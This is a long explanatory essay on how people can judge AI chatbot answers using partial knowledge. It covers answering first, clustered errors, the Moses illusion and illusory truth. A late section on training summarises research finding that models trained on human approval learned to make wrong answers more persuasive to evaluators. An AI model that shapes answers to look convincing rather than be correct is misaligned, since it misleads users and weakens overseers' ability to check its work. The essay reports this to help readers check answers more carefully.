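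Writing down what a right answer has to satisfy also helps, especially for people who can recognise an answer but not recall it. The person trying to remember *Memento* could only have written "don't know" for the title, but could have added the tattoos, the memory loss and the reversed order of the scenes.

Fischhoff's experiment shows why it is better to do this beforehand. The passage on the Gurkha war mentions that British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who read that the British had won rated the importance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, someone who reads "*Insomnia*" before making a list might decide that the tattoos came from some other film.

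They read the AI's answer only after that. The experiments below tested the main step, answering before reading, but not the written list of requirements.

### Does answering first help?

Answering first is a cognitive forcing function, a feature of a task that interrupts quick judgments and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider another diagnosis before accepting the first.

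Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three such features on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, and it was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first and could then change their answer, or had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

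When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people who had one of the three forcing features and 49% for people with no AI. The forcing features also reduced overreliance (accepting a wrong AI answer) from 64% to 48%. But the results for the forcing features combine all three, and the three did not differ significantly, so answering first may have worked no better than a 30-second delay.

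The forcing features also didn't improve people's results overall. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. They did much better with the features when the AI was wrong, so they must have done a little worse when it was right, with some rejecting good advice. The published averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of answering first, with no other intervention, on experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and said which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's assessment, and could then revise them.

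The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI slightly less often than those who didn't, on 89% of findings compared with 91%. When the AI reported that something was present, the two groups agreed with it 65% and 71% of the time. The difference came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. For critical findings, the rates were 65% and 67%.

Whether this independence helped depended on whether the AI was right. On the findings where experts are least likely to disagree about the truth, radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others.

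These two studies suggest a rough rule for when answering first is worthwhile. Say that it raises people's accuracy by *G* points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by *L* points when the AI is right. If the AI is wrong on a share *e* of questions, answering first improves overall accuracy only when

*e* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

For the meals, *G* is 19 and *L* is about 5, so the AI would have to be wrong more than 21% of the time for answering first to help. It was wrong 25% of the time, and there was almost no overall gain. For the X-rays, *G* is 4 and *L* is 2, so the threshold is 33%, but that AI was wrong on only about 6% of all findings. The X-ray differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the exact thresholds are unreliable. Still, the more reliable the AI is on a type of question, the less likely answering first is to help.

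Earlier experiments with members of the public are also inconclusive. Fogliato and colleagues report that people in Green and Chen's experiment made slightly better predictions when they answered first, but that their own experiment, which had a similar design, found no difference.

Much of the loss comes from people sticking to their first answer. The eight radiologists who answered first changed their minds on 70 of 10,560 findings, and on 5% of those where they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate. When they had reported something the AI had not, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the other radiologists. So answering first may also make people less likely to look for an outside check. People would do better to treat their written answer as a record of what they thought, and to expect to change it fairly often.

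People do revise their answers in some settings. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recorded people's answers before and after a conversation with a language model, GPT-3.5 in at least part of the study. The probability they gave to the correct answer rose from 0.52 to 0.75, and they moved less towards the model's guess when it was wrong. Because this compares the same people before and after the conversation, it can't show whether reading the model's answer first would have helped or hurt them.

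People also find answering first annoying. The radiologists who did it spent about as long on each X-ray as the others, averaging 189 seconds compared with 191. But they rated the AI's contribution to their speed at 2.5 out of 7, while the others rated it 4.2, and they found the AI useful for 17% of the images instead of 36%. This could be because an AI answer seen after the work is done either matches their own, which adds little, or reopens a question they thought they had finished. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study likewise found the system more complex with the forcing features. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, and they may have needed the least help.

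Some people stay independent without answering first. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) observed how people worked with a chatbot, and found that those who overrelied on it least tended to read its reply and then do the task themselves. One of them, who had to rank tools for use on the moon, asked the chatbot about conditions there and how each tool might help, and then ranked the tools alone. Some of those who overrelied more asked for the ranking and copied it. The first approach may simply come more easily to people who are good at such tasks. But it would suit someone who has written "don't know" and wants another try before seeing an answer. They could ask the chatbot to remind them of the plot of *Bend It Like Beckham*, and see whether that helps them remember the colour of the shirts.

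## Comparing the answer with what you partly know

In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. He knew this was wrong because he had written the paper. Illingworth (2026) explains in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* that he and a colleague ran poetry workshops with two community groups and analysed the poems people wrote about environmental change. They did not study memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper. The summary also gave the publication year as 2019 instead of 2018.

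Illingworth thinks he could not have told from the summary that anything was wrong if the paper had been somebody else's. That is true of someone who knows nothing about the paper, but a person who had been to one of the workshops might remember people writing poems and nobody testing their memory. They couldn't have summarised the paper themselves, but they would have had good reason to doubt the 27%, though probably not the year.

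People with partial knowledge can often judge some of an answer's claims. To do this they have to consider each claim separately, because a general sense that the answer sounds right doesn't distinguish the claims they know about from the ones they don't.

### Known, half-known and unknown claims

Suppose the person who recognised *Memento* asks the chatbot for more about the film. They read that it came out in 2000, that it stars Guy Pearce as a man who can't form new memories, and that the colour scenes run in reverse order. They also read that Nolan took the idea from a short story by his brother and shot the film in 25 days. All of this is true, but the person doesn't know that yet.

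| Claim | What the person remembers | What they can tell |
|---|---|---|
| The man can't form new memories | This clearly | It is right |
| The colour scenes run in reverse order | This clearly | It is right |
| Guy Pearce plays him | The actor's face, but not his name | It could be right, though Tom Cruise could not |
| The film came out in 2000 | Seeing it in the early 2000s | It could be right, though 2009 could not |
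| The idea came from a short story | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nolan shot it in 25 days | Nothing | Nothing |

A person knows a claim if they could have stated it before reading the answer. This is another reason to write down what a right answer has to satisfy, as the previous section suggested. If "reverse order" is on the list, they knew it. If a claim seems obvious only after they read it, that may be hindsight bias, and they should treat the claim as half known.

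If you partly know a claim, you can mostly use it to refute an answer but not to confirm it, and if you don't know the claim at all, you can't do either. The person would have accepted 35 days as easily as 25.

The person knows the memory loss is right, but they mentioned it in their question, so the chatbot could have repeated it without knowing anything about the film. The reverse order is better evidence because the person hadn't mentioned it.

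It also helps to know how facts fit together. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), a study of how specialists judge AI answers about research papers, one expert caught an error because the answer treated two mutually exclusive states as compatible. Likewise, someone who knows only that Illingworth's study analysed poems can reject any claim that it reported a percentage for memory.

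This comparison works only if people notice when a detail in the answer contradicts something they know. They sometimes miss the contradiction, a mistake that psychologists call a semantic illusion.

### From known claims to unknown ones

If an answer is right about everything a person already knows, they should trust the rest of it more if errors tend to cluster, so that some answers are correct throughout and others contain several mistakes. For example, a chatbot might have plenty of information about one film and be guessing about another.

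The size of the effect depends on how strongly errors cluster. The numbers here are assumptions chosen to show the reasoning, not measurements. Suppose that 80% of answers are well grounded and 98% of their claims are right, while the other 20% are poorly grounded and only 70% of their claims are right. Before checking anything, the chance that a particular claim is right is

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 92.4%

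Now suppose the reader knows four of the claims in an answer, and all four are right. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are well grounded, and in about 738 of those all four claims will be right (800 × 0.98⁴). Of the 200 poorly grounded answers, about 48 will pass the same test (200 × 0.70⁴). So 786 answers pass, and 738 of them, or 93.9%, are well grounded. The chance that the next claim is right is therefore

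0.939 × 0.98 + 0.061 × 0.70 = 96.3%

The rise from 92.4% to 96.3% roughly halves the chance of an error, from 7.6% to 3.7%. More known claims would add little. Ten right claims would bring the figure to 97.8%, and no number of them could raise it past 98%, because even well-grounded answers contain some mistakes.

Under these assumptions, finding one error among the known claims should lower the reader's trust much more than finding none should raise it. If three of the four are right and one is wrong, the chance that the next claim is right falls to 81.8%.

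The gain disappears if errors are independent. Suppose every claim has a 92.4% chance of being right, whatever answer it appears in. Then the fifth claim's chance stays at 92.4% even after you find that the other four are right, just as a fair coin's chance of landing heads stays at 50% after four heads.

It also nearly disappears if the claims people know are the widely published ones. Thousands of reviews mention that *Memento* runs in reverse, and far fewer mention how long Nolan took to shoot it. A chatbot may get the first fact right even when the rest of its answer is mostly guesswork. Suppose that in poorly grounded answers, widely published claims are right 95% of the time and more obscure ones still only 70% of the time. Finding that four widely published claims are right then raises the chance that an obscure one is right from 92.4% to only 92.9%.

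The calculation so far applies to a reader who judges the four claims perfectly. If the reader only half knows them, and accepts every right claim but also half of the wrong ones, accepting all four raises the chance to 94.7%. If the reader would accept any claim, right or wrong, accepting all four leaves the chance unchanged.

| What the reader finds | Chance that the next claim is right |
|---|---|
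| No known claims | 92.4% |
| One known claim, right | 93.8% |
| Four known claims, all right | 96.3% |
| Four known claims, one of them wrong | 81.8% |
| Four half-known claims, all accepted | 94.7% |
| Four widely published claims, all right | 92.9% |
| Four right claims, if errors are independent | 92.4% |

People should therefore test an AI on the most obscure thing they know about the subject. Someone who remembers that the motel clerk in *Memento* rented the hero two rooms could ask what the clerk did. If the chatbot gets that right, it probably has detailed information about the film. A correct answer about a well-known part of the film wouldn't show that.

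Even this may not catch the mistake Illingworth now sees most, which is a summary that overstates the findings of a real paper, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause. He writes that AI tools have almost stopped giving him references that don't exist. He also cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts, in which most of the ten models tested generalised more broadly than the originals. Somebody who half knows a paper may correctly recognise its topic, authors and method in a summary. But a summary can get those details right and still exaggerate the conclusion, so they are little evidence that the conclusion is sound.

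### What researchers do with what they know

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed 16 academic researchers as they used chatbots for tasks from their own work, such as finding or summarising papers. In each session, the participants worked for half an hour while saying what they were thinking. They learned only afterwards that the study was about checking.

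All 16 compared answers with what they already knew about the topic or the source. A mismatch could prompt them to check the answer. Two researchers, for example, went back to the source because they thought the chatbot had misattributed a claim.

Familiar names and ideas could have the opposite effect. One researcher was developing a proposal about race and feminist movements when the chatbot suggested "intersectionality". She knew the term and Kimberlé Crenshaw's work, so she decided to build on it without checking further, though she planned to use a digital library later. Recognising the term was a good reason to think it relevant, but not to believe anything else in the answer.

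The researchers who asked for summaries checked selectively when they already knew the paper, and often accepted the summary without checking when they didn't. They had more reason to check when the paper was new to them, since they had the least to compare the summary with. But if people check only when an answer conflicts with something they know, they will rarely check answers on subjects they know nothing about.

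The same habit appears in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), where about half of the participants said they check only some answers. One checks only when an answer seems wrong or unclear, but most readers of Illingworth's summary would not have caught the 27% that way. Another has a better rule and is more likely to check when they can't judge an answer well from their own knowledge, when it seems illogical, or when a mistake would matter.

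Six of the 16 researchers noticed mistakes and accepted them. One saw that the chatbot had written "GPT-4" where the paper had used GPT-4v, a version that can process images, and decided that it made no difference. She did check what the chatbot had told her about where the data came from, because she needed to know that. The GPT-4 mistake may not have mattered for her task, but if errors cluster, even a trivial mistake is a reason to check important claims more carefully.

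Another researcher, who had received inaccurate quotations before, looked up one quotation in the original paper. The quotation wasn't exact, because its two halves came from separate sentences of the same paragraph, but she concluded that it was correct and didn't check the next two. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this a "state of trust". In the calculation above, one right claim raises the chance that the next is right only from 92.4% to 93.8%.

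Chatbot replies often began with a paraphrase of the request, which also led people to trust that the rest would match. One researcher wanted papers about storytelling in the design of health projects, and the first paragraph of the reply mentioned storytelling. He realised only after going back through the conversation that the suggested papers were about something else. Another researcher had learned to skip the first paragraph of replies.

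The study is too small to show how common any of this is. It may also make people seem more careful than they are, because people thinking aloud don't mention most of their quick decisions not to check. Most of the researchers used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and newer models are now better. If newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, people who check only when an answer conflicts with what they already know will check even less often.

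### When an explanation helps

Someone who can't judge an answer might ask the AI to explain it. The explanation adds claims, and the person may already know whether some of them are true. Whether this helps depends on what they can compare the explanation with.

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024), Zhang, Buchner and colleagues had 200 people read short biographies and decide whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession. For about half of the participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the suggestion.

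The researchers wanted to know whether the highlighting helped more on easy biographies or on hard ones. They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular profession, the difficulty score is

*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

When everybody agrees, *d* is 0. When people spread their answers evenly over the five professions, *a* is 0.2 and *d* is 1. A biography that 84% of people put down as a surgeon's has a score of 0.2. (It would have the same score if the person were really a physician, because the formula measures agreement and takes no account of who is right.)

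The study focused on 14 biographies for which the AI's suggestion was wrong, with scores from 0.1 to 0.66. On the easy ones, people who saw the highlighting accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones the highlighting may even have made people more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. Zhang and colleagues think that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to compare the AI's reasons with. For example, someone who can tell that a biography describes a surgeon can see that the highlighted words are irrelevant, but a highlighted "research" won't help someone decide between professor and psychologist.

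The evidence for this is fairly weak. The benefit shrank significantly as the biographies got harder when measured by how often people agreed with wrong suggestions, but not when measured by how often they got the profession right. Even on the easy biographies, people who saw the highlighting did worse than people who had no AI. The experiment, from June 2023, used a simple program that classified biographies by the words in them, so its explanations were cruder than those a chatbot can offer.

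An earlier set of experiments seems to contradict it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found that explanations reduced overreliance on hard tasks and made no difference on easy or medium ones. Across five studies, 731 people chose which of a maze's four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

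In a maze of 10 by 10 squares, people can find the exit about as easily as they can check a suggested route. In a maze of 50 by 50, finding the exit takes a lot of effort, but they can still follow a coloured line and see whether it crosses a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and their other results fit this. Written directions such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace through the maze, worked no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version.

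Zhang and colleagues point out that the two papers use "hard" in different senses. A large maze is hard because it takes a long time to solve, though anyone can recognise a wall. A biography is hard when several answers seem plausible, even if it takes no longer to read than an easy one. People can check a maze solution, like the factors of 8,633, without knowing anything in advance. The biographies are more like most factual questions, where people need some knowledge before the explanation helps.

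A chatbot's explanation also lacks anything that makes its mistakes visible. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against documents. Those shown relevant passages worked faster than those given the full text, with comparable accuracy. Those shown an AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also quick, but they relied on the AI too much and made more mistakes. There were signs that long answers made this worse.

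Asking for details one can recognise is better than asking for reasons that merely sound good. Someone who isn't sure about *Memento* could ask how the film begins. If the chatbot describes a Polaroid photograph fading instead of developing, they may remember the scene. But if someone who knows nothing about Paraguay's money asks about the guaraní, the chatbot may say that it replaced the peso, which is one more claim they can't judge.

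### Can people and AI do better together?

If people's partial knowledge helps them correct an AI, the two together should do better than either alone. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered some multiple-choice questions alone and others after chatting with an AI assistant they knew was unreliable. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on school, university and professional subjects. The others were about stories of around 5,000 words, which people had only five minutes to use.

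| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, with the best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |

In their notes, people said they learned to trust the assistant on facts more than on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many asked it for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, and one said this kept false answers from influencing them. People also asked about each option in a new conversation to see whether the replies contradicted each other. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked for it in the text.

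The results come from only eight people, four for each kind of question. The researchers left out the best performer in each group of five because these two did better alone than the AI, and the study was about people who know less than the AI. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could have learned which methods worked, although their scores barely rose over time. They were still confidently wrong sometimes. When the researchers combined the four people's answers to the exam questions, the combined answers with 99% confidence, the highest possible, were right 81% of the time.

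It isn't clear that people did so well by catching the AI's mistakes. They might simply have answered the questions they knew and copied the AI on the rest. The exam questions had four options, so if people either knew an answer or guessed blindly, a score of 57% means that they knew about 43% of the answers. Suppose they gave those and copied the AI on the other 57%, and that it was right on 66% of them. They would have scored

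0.43 + 0.57 × 0.66 = 81%

That estimate is higher than the 75% they achieved. It is generous, because the AI probably did worse on questions that people found hard, and people don't always know when they know something. But it shows that two sources with different gaps in knowledge can produce a gain like this without anyone judging the AI's answers.

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues came to a similar view in *Confirmation bias*, after reanalysing the data from Bowman's exam questions. People were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the AI, which would be surprising if careful questioning explained the gain, though people may also have talked longer about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues argue that this advantage will shrink as models learn more of what people know.

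The researchers chose subjects that few people know for their own experiment, including contract law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the 192 participants scored barely above chance when working alone. The AI answered 75% of the questions correctly, and people answered 71% correctly after talking to it, even though the researchers had taught them the methods that Bowman's participants recommended. People with almost no knowledge of their own would therefore have scored higher by copying the AI every time.

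In 72 conversations, people still chose the right answer even though the AI had got the question wrong when the researchers asked it directly. In 20 of these, the AI gave the right answer this time. In 40, people got the AI to contradict itself, put together the right answer from several replies, or did both. Only one person reported already knowing the answer. People can therefore sometimes detect an error without knowing the subject, by comparing an AI's claims with each other.

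Those participants talked to GPT-3.5. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) reports a larger test with GPT-4o and a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, on 396 MMLU questions about mathematics, physics and moral judgments. On the mathematics questions, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone.

Some participants answered each question first by themselves and then with an AI. With the AI, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, using the AI improves a person's score unless they already get more than about 84% of the questions right.

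People using GPT-4o got fewer questions right than GPT-4o did alone, mainly because it often didn't give them the right answer, rather than because they rejected it. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which people got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given them the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because people had left out information or asked a slightly different question. People should therefore check that they have told the AI the parts of the question that matter before comparing its answer with what they know.

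Participants sometimes chose the right answer when the AI never gave it, more often with the weaker model. They beat Llama working alone on 44% of the questions, but beat GPT-4o on only 15%. Both models are old, and nobody has repeated this comparison with their successors. If the pattern holds, then as AI improves, people will find fewer mistakes they can correct and will need more obscure knowledge to correct them.

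## Why wrong answers can feel right

People can know enough to reject a wrong answer and still accept it. Suppose a chatbot describes *Memento* as the film about a man who has forgotten his whole life up to the attack on his wife. Someone who remembers the film well might agree, even though the hero remembers his life before the attack and can't form new memories. The attack and the memory loss are both in the film, so it is easy to overlook the mistake about which memories he lost.

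Psychologists have studied mistakes like this for more than forty years, mostly with trivia questions, and have found several reasons why people sometimes accept a wrong answer even when they know enough to reject it.

### The Moses illusion

In experiments published in 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people how many of each animal Moses took on the ark. People usually answer "two", even when they know that the ark was Noah's. As Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) recount in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Erickson and Mattson told people beforehand that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. They then asked four such questions, and people who knew the relevant facts still answered 52.3% of them as if nothing were wrong.

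In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson put the wrong name at the front of a statement, "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked people whether it was true or false. People now missed the error 26.5% of the time. In a third experiment, they replaced Moses with other names. The closer a name was in meaning to Noah, the more people missed the error, and the illusion disappeared when the name was Nixon.

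The leading explanation is partial matching, the idea that people compare only some parts of a sentence with what they remember and accept the sentence if enough of those parts fit. Moses fits well enough because he is a bearded leader from the early books of the Bible, whereas Nixon does not fit.

Another possibility is that people notice the mistake and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Reder and Kusbit tested this by telling some people to take each question literally and others to ignore small inconsistencies. If people were noticing the mistakes and overlooking them, taking the questions literally should have been easier because it saves a step, but it was harder. Speckmann and Unkelbach found a similar result when they gave 98 students "can't say" as an option on every question. The students had no need to be polite, yet they still answered 49% of the distorted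 questions as if nothing were wrong with them.

A chatbot's mistakes tend to resemble Moses more than Nixon, as when it gives Costa Rica's colón as the currency of Nicaragua.

The drop from 52.3% to 26.5% also suggests which mistakes people are most likely to miss. The original question directs attention to the number of animals and mentions Moses as background, while the true-or-false version makes him the subject of the sentence. The format changed too, so his new position may not explain the whole drop, though other researchers have also found that focus matters. Someone who has asked for the title of a film will look hard at the title, but will probably pay less attention to the actor, year and award that come with it. A wrong name among those details would be in the background, as Moses was in the original question.

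The warning sign is a name or date that fits the subject but that the reader hasn't connected with this particular fact. Readers can test the connection by covering the name or date and trying to fill it in. Most people who overlook the error in "Moses took the animals on the ark" can answer "Noah" when asked who took them.

### Knowing the fact and not using it

Marsh and Umanath (2014) call this kind of failure "knowledge neglect", in which people have the knowledge that would expose an error but don't use it. Partial matching is one explanation for it.

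People may miss an error because they never knew the correct fact, so researchers usually ask for the fact directly and count only the people who can supply it. Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake? The role of knowledge neglect in misinformation* (2020) describes a study that did this with Duke University students, who still failed to notice the error in 41% of distorted questions.

Speckmann and Unkelbach measured how much less often people fall for distorted questions when they know the right answer. They gave 200 people online 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and included the option "This question can't be answered in this form". Afterwards they asked for each fact directly, for example which biblical figure took two of each animal on the ark. People fell for the error on 54% of all the distorted questions and on 52% of those where they could supply the right name,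 so knowing the fact gave them almost no protection.

People who miss an error in a question still seem to notice, at least faintly, that something is wrong. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) asked 100 people 20 questions, half of them distorted, such as who found the glass slipper that Snow White left at the ball. People had five seconds to give a first answer while remembering a pattern of crosses, which left them little chance to think. They then rated their confidence, which averaged 72.1% when they got a distorted question wrong and 90.3% when they got a normal question right.

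A small drop in confidence is therefore a reason to reread the sentence, but it is an unreliable warning. Someone who is 72% sure of an answer will usually go ahead with it. Beucler and colleagues also found that people doubted their mistakes less on the questions where the illusion was strongest.

### Repetition and ease of reading

People are more likely to believe a claim if they have seen it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In the usual experiment, people first read a set of statements, some true and some false, and rate how interesting they are. Later they judge whether statements in a longer list, which mixes the earlier ones with new ones, are true. They judge the repeated statements true more often than the new ones, whether or not the statements are actually true.

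Most researchers think wrong answers can feel right because of fluency, which is how easily people read and understand a statement. Repetition makes a statement easier to read, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

Repeating a statement can make it seem truer, even to people who know about the subject. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, when they included statements on matters that people did know about. Researchers had long assumed that repetition had this effect only when people didn't know the answer, so someone who knew that the Pacific is the largest ocean wouldn't start to believe it is the Atlantic after reading so twice.

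They then compared two accounts of how people judge a statement. Let *K* be the chance that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge, *F* the chance that fluency settles the matter, and *G* the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. If people consult their knowledge first and rely on fluency only when that fails, the chance that they accept a false statement is

(1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]

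If fluency comes first, and people search their memory only when a statement doesn't read easily, the chance is

*F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*

Whether knowledge or fluency comes first makes a large difference for someone who knows the subject. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a person retrieves the right fact 80% of the time and otherwise guesses "true" half the time, and that repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.2. The chance of accepting the false statement then rises from 11% to 12% if knowledge comes first, and from 19% to 28% if fluency does.

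Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first account fitted their data better than the knowledge-first account. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this, partly because the knowledge-first model in the original comparison had more unknown parameters than the data could determine. That model also made the doubtful assumption that people retrieve what they know equally well whether the statement is true or false. A false statement resembles the fact stored in memory less closely than a true one does, so it is a worse prompt for recalling that fact. Even if the right fact comes to mind, the person still has to notice that it contradicts the statement.

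The encoding specificity principle, which may explain why the surname Cooper alone failed to remind students of the novelist, also makes errors harder to catch by recognition. A wrong answer is less likely to remind people of what they know against it than a right answer is to remind them of what confirms it.

Once the knowledge-first model was revised to allow for this, the two models explained seven earlier data sets about equally well. A new experiment with 198 people then distinguished between them by adding clearly implausible false statements. Repetition still made people slightly more willing to call these true, but the effect was smaller than for plausible falsehoods (0.17 against 0.25 on Cohen's *d*, a standardised measure of effect size). Only the knowledge-first model fitted these results.

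In a second experiment, 126 students read a hint before each statement. Before "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", for example, some read that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Helpful hints made the students much better at telling true statements from false ones, yet the effect of repetition stayed about the same. Knowledge probably does take priority when people retrieve it, but it doesn't make them immune to repetition.

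Chatbot users often see the same claim repeated. A long reply may state it in the first paragraph, under a later heading and again in the closing summary, and the user may have just read it in a search engine's AI overview. These repeats are weak evidence that the claim is true, because they may all come from one mistake, but each one makes the claim easier to read the next time.

When a claim feels familiar, readers can try to recall where else they have met it. If they remember a teacher, a book or a particular argument with a friend, they can judge how good that source was. Otherwise, the claim may feel familiar only because the AI's answer mentioned it a paragraph earlier.

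### Wrong answers that last

A person who misses an error may also carry it into the next check. *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) found that people who failed to notice errors in questions later remembered the facts less well. Roediger and Marsh (2005) reported a similar effect with multiple-choice tests, where students sometimes picked up plausible wrong options and later gave them as answers.

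People who learn a wrong fact usually still have the right one in memory. According to Marsh, Cantor and Brashier (2016), in *Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep*, people acquire true and false beliefs by the same processes and can end up remembering competing versions of a fact. Someone who once believed that *Memento* came out in 2002 may later find that both 2000 and 2002 sound right. Hindsight bias can then make them think they knew the date before they asked.

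*Are you sure?* (Arcos, Hausman and Storm, 2023) reports mixed evidence on whether learning that a claim is false protects people from being misled by it. In three experiments, students read statements about history, 40 of them true and 10 false, such as "Tomatoes are originally from Ecuador". Some students saw each statement with a label, true or false. Others guessed whether it was true before they saw the label. In the first two experiments, a third group read only the true statements.

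At the end, the students saw each false statement beside a corrected version and chose the one they thought was true. Someone who knew nothing would get half right by guessing.

| Experiment | Delay before the test | Saw the labels at once | Guessed, then saw the labels | Never saw the false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 72% | 74% | 66% |
| 2 | None | 68% | 65% | 67% |
| 3 | 12 minutes | 68% | 59% | – |

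Seeing a false statement with its label helped in the first experiment but made no difference in the second. In the third, students watched a 12-minute video about flooding before the test, and those who had guessed first did significantly worse than those who had seen the labels right away. They still picked the false statements 41% of the time, even though they had all learned less than an hour earlier that the statements were false.

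One result out of three doesn't support a strong conclusion. Arcos and colleagues don't know whether the delay caused the difference, and they excluded 63 of the 228 participants in the third experiment, mainly because of a software fault or because the participants had attempted none of the recall questions. The students also knew almost nothing about the statements and could hardly tell the true ones from the false when they guessed.

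These students read the false statement first and then judged it, so the result doesn't count against the advice to commit to an answer before reading the AI's. They were like someone who tries a recognition check on a subject they know nothing about. Such a person gains little from it and may remember the false claim better than the correction.

Part of the problem may be that the students learned that tomatoes don't come from Ecuador but not where they do. Arcos and colleagues think learning the correct origin would probably have helped. So when someone catches a wrong answer, it is worth finding the right one too, even if they no longer need it.

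Once a false belief is established, it feels like any other knowledge, and people cannot reliably spot it by introspection. Having written "don't know" before reading the AI's answer helps here too.

### What is different about AI text

People made all of these mistakes long before chatbots existed. AI text could make them more common because it is usually easy to read and because companies train their models partly on what people approve of.

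Constable, Rajsic and colleagues (2025), in *The paradox of information abundance*, compared answers from ChatGPT with Google's featured snippets, the short extracts that appear above the search results. People typed in 20 queries. Some asked for trivia, such as the largest city in Venezuela, and others asked how to do something, such as stand on a surfboard. They saw only the text of each answer and rated how trustworthy and how easy to understand it was. Then they took a surprise multiple-choice test.

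For the how-to queries, people found ChatGPT's more detailed answers more trustworthy and informative. But they recognised more of the right options on the test after reading Google's shorter ones. Constable and colleagues suggest that a fluent style can mislead people about how much they have taken in.

Another possible explanation for the test scores is simply that a short answer leaves less to remember. The study also didn't measure whether people accepted wrong answers, but it does show that people can trust an answer more and retain less of it. This matters for recognition checks because readers can compare an answer with what they know only if they have taken in what it claims. After reading a long and pleasant explanation, they can look away from the screen and try to repeat the main steps. If they can't, their feeling that the explanation made sense is a poor reason to accept it.

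The second feature comes from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rated highly more likely. If raters sometimes approve of a wrong answer because it looks right, training will make such answers more likely too.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested models on question answering and programming. They found that after training on human approval, a model's wrong answers were more persuasive, and evaluators accepted more of them.

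They also tried rewarding the model only for being right, which meant matching the correct answer on the questions and passing every test on the programs. The model's answers became more accurate, but evaluators approved of them only slightly more often, or even less often. On the questions, they had not rewarded the model for explaining itself well. Its explanations were mostly unconvincing, and people tended to answer that they were unsure.

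How convincing an answer is can vary independently of its accuracy, so a checker who relies on persuasiveness will accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. This is an early result from a few experiments, and it doesn't show how large the effect is in current chatbots. Companies can also reward correctness directly when they can test it, as with code. For a question about a half-remembered film, they may have only the opinion of a rater, who is also checking by recognition.

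### Do trivia experiments overstate the danger?

One could object that these experiments were designed to trick people who had no reason to care about the answers. Someone who depends on an answer will pay attention, may be an expert, and has heard many times that chatbots make mistakes.

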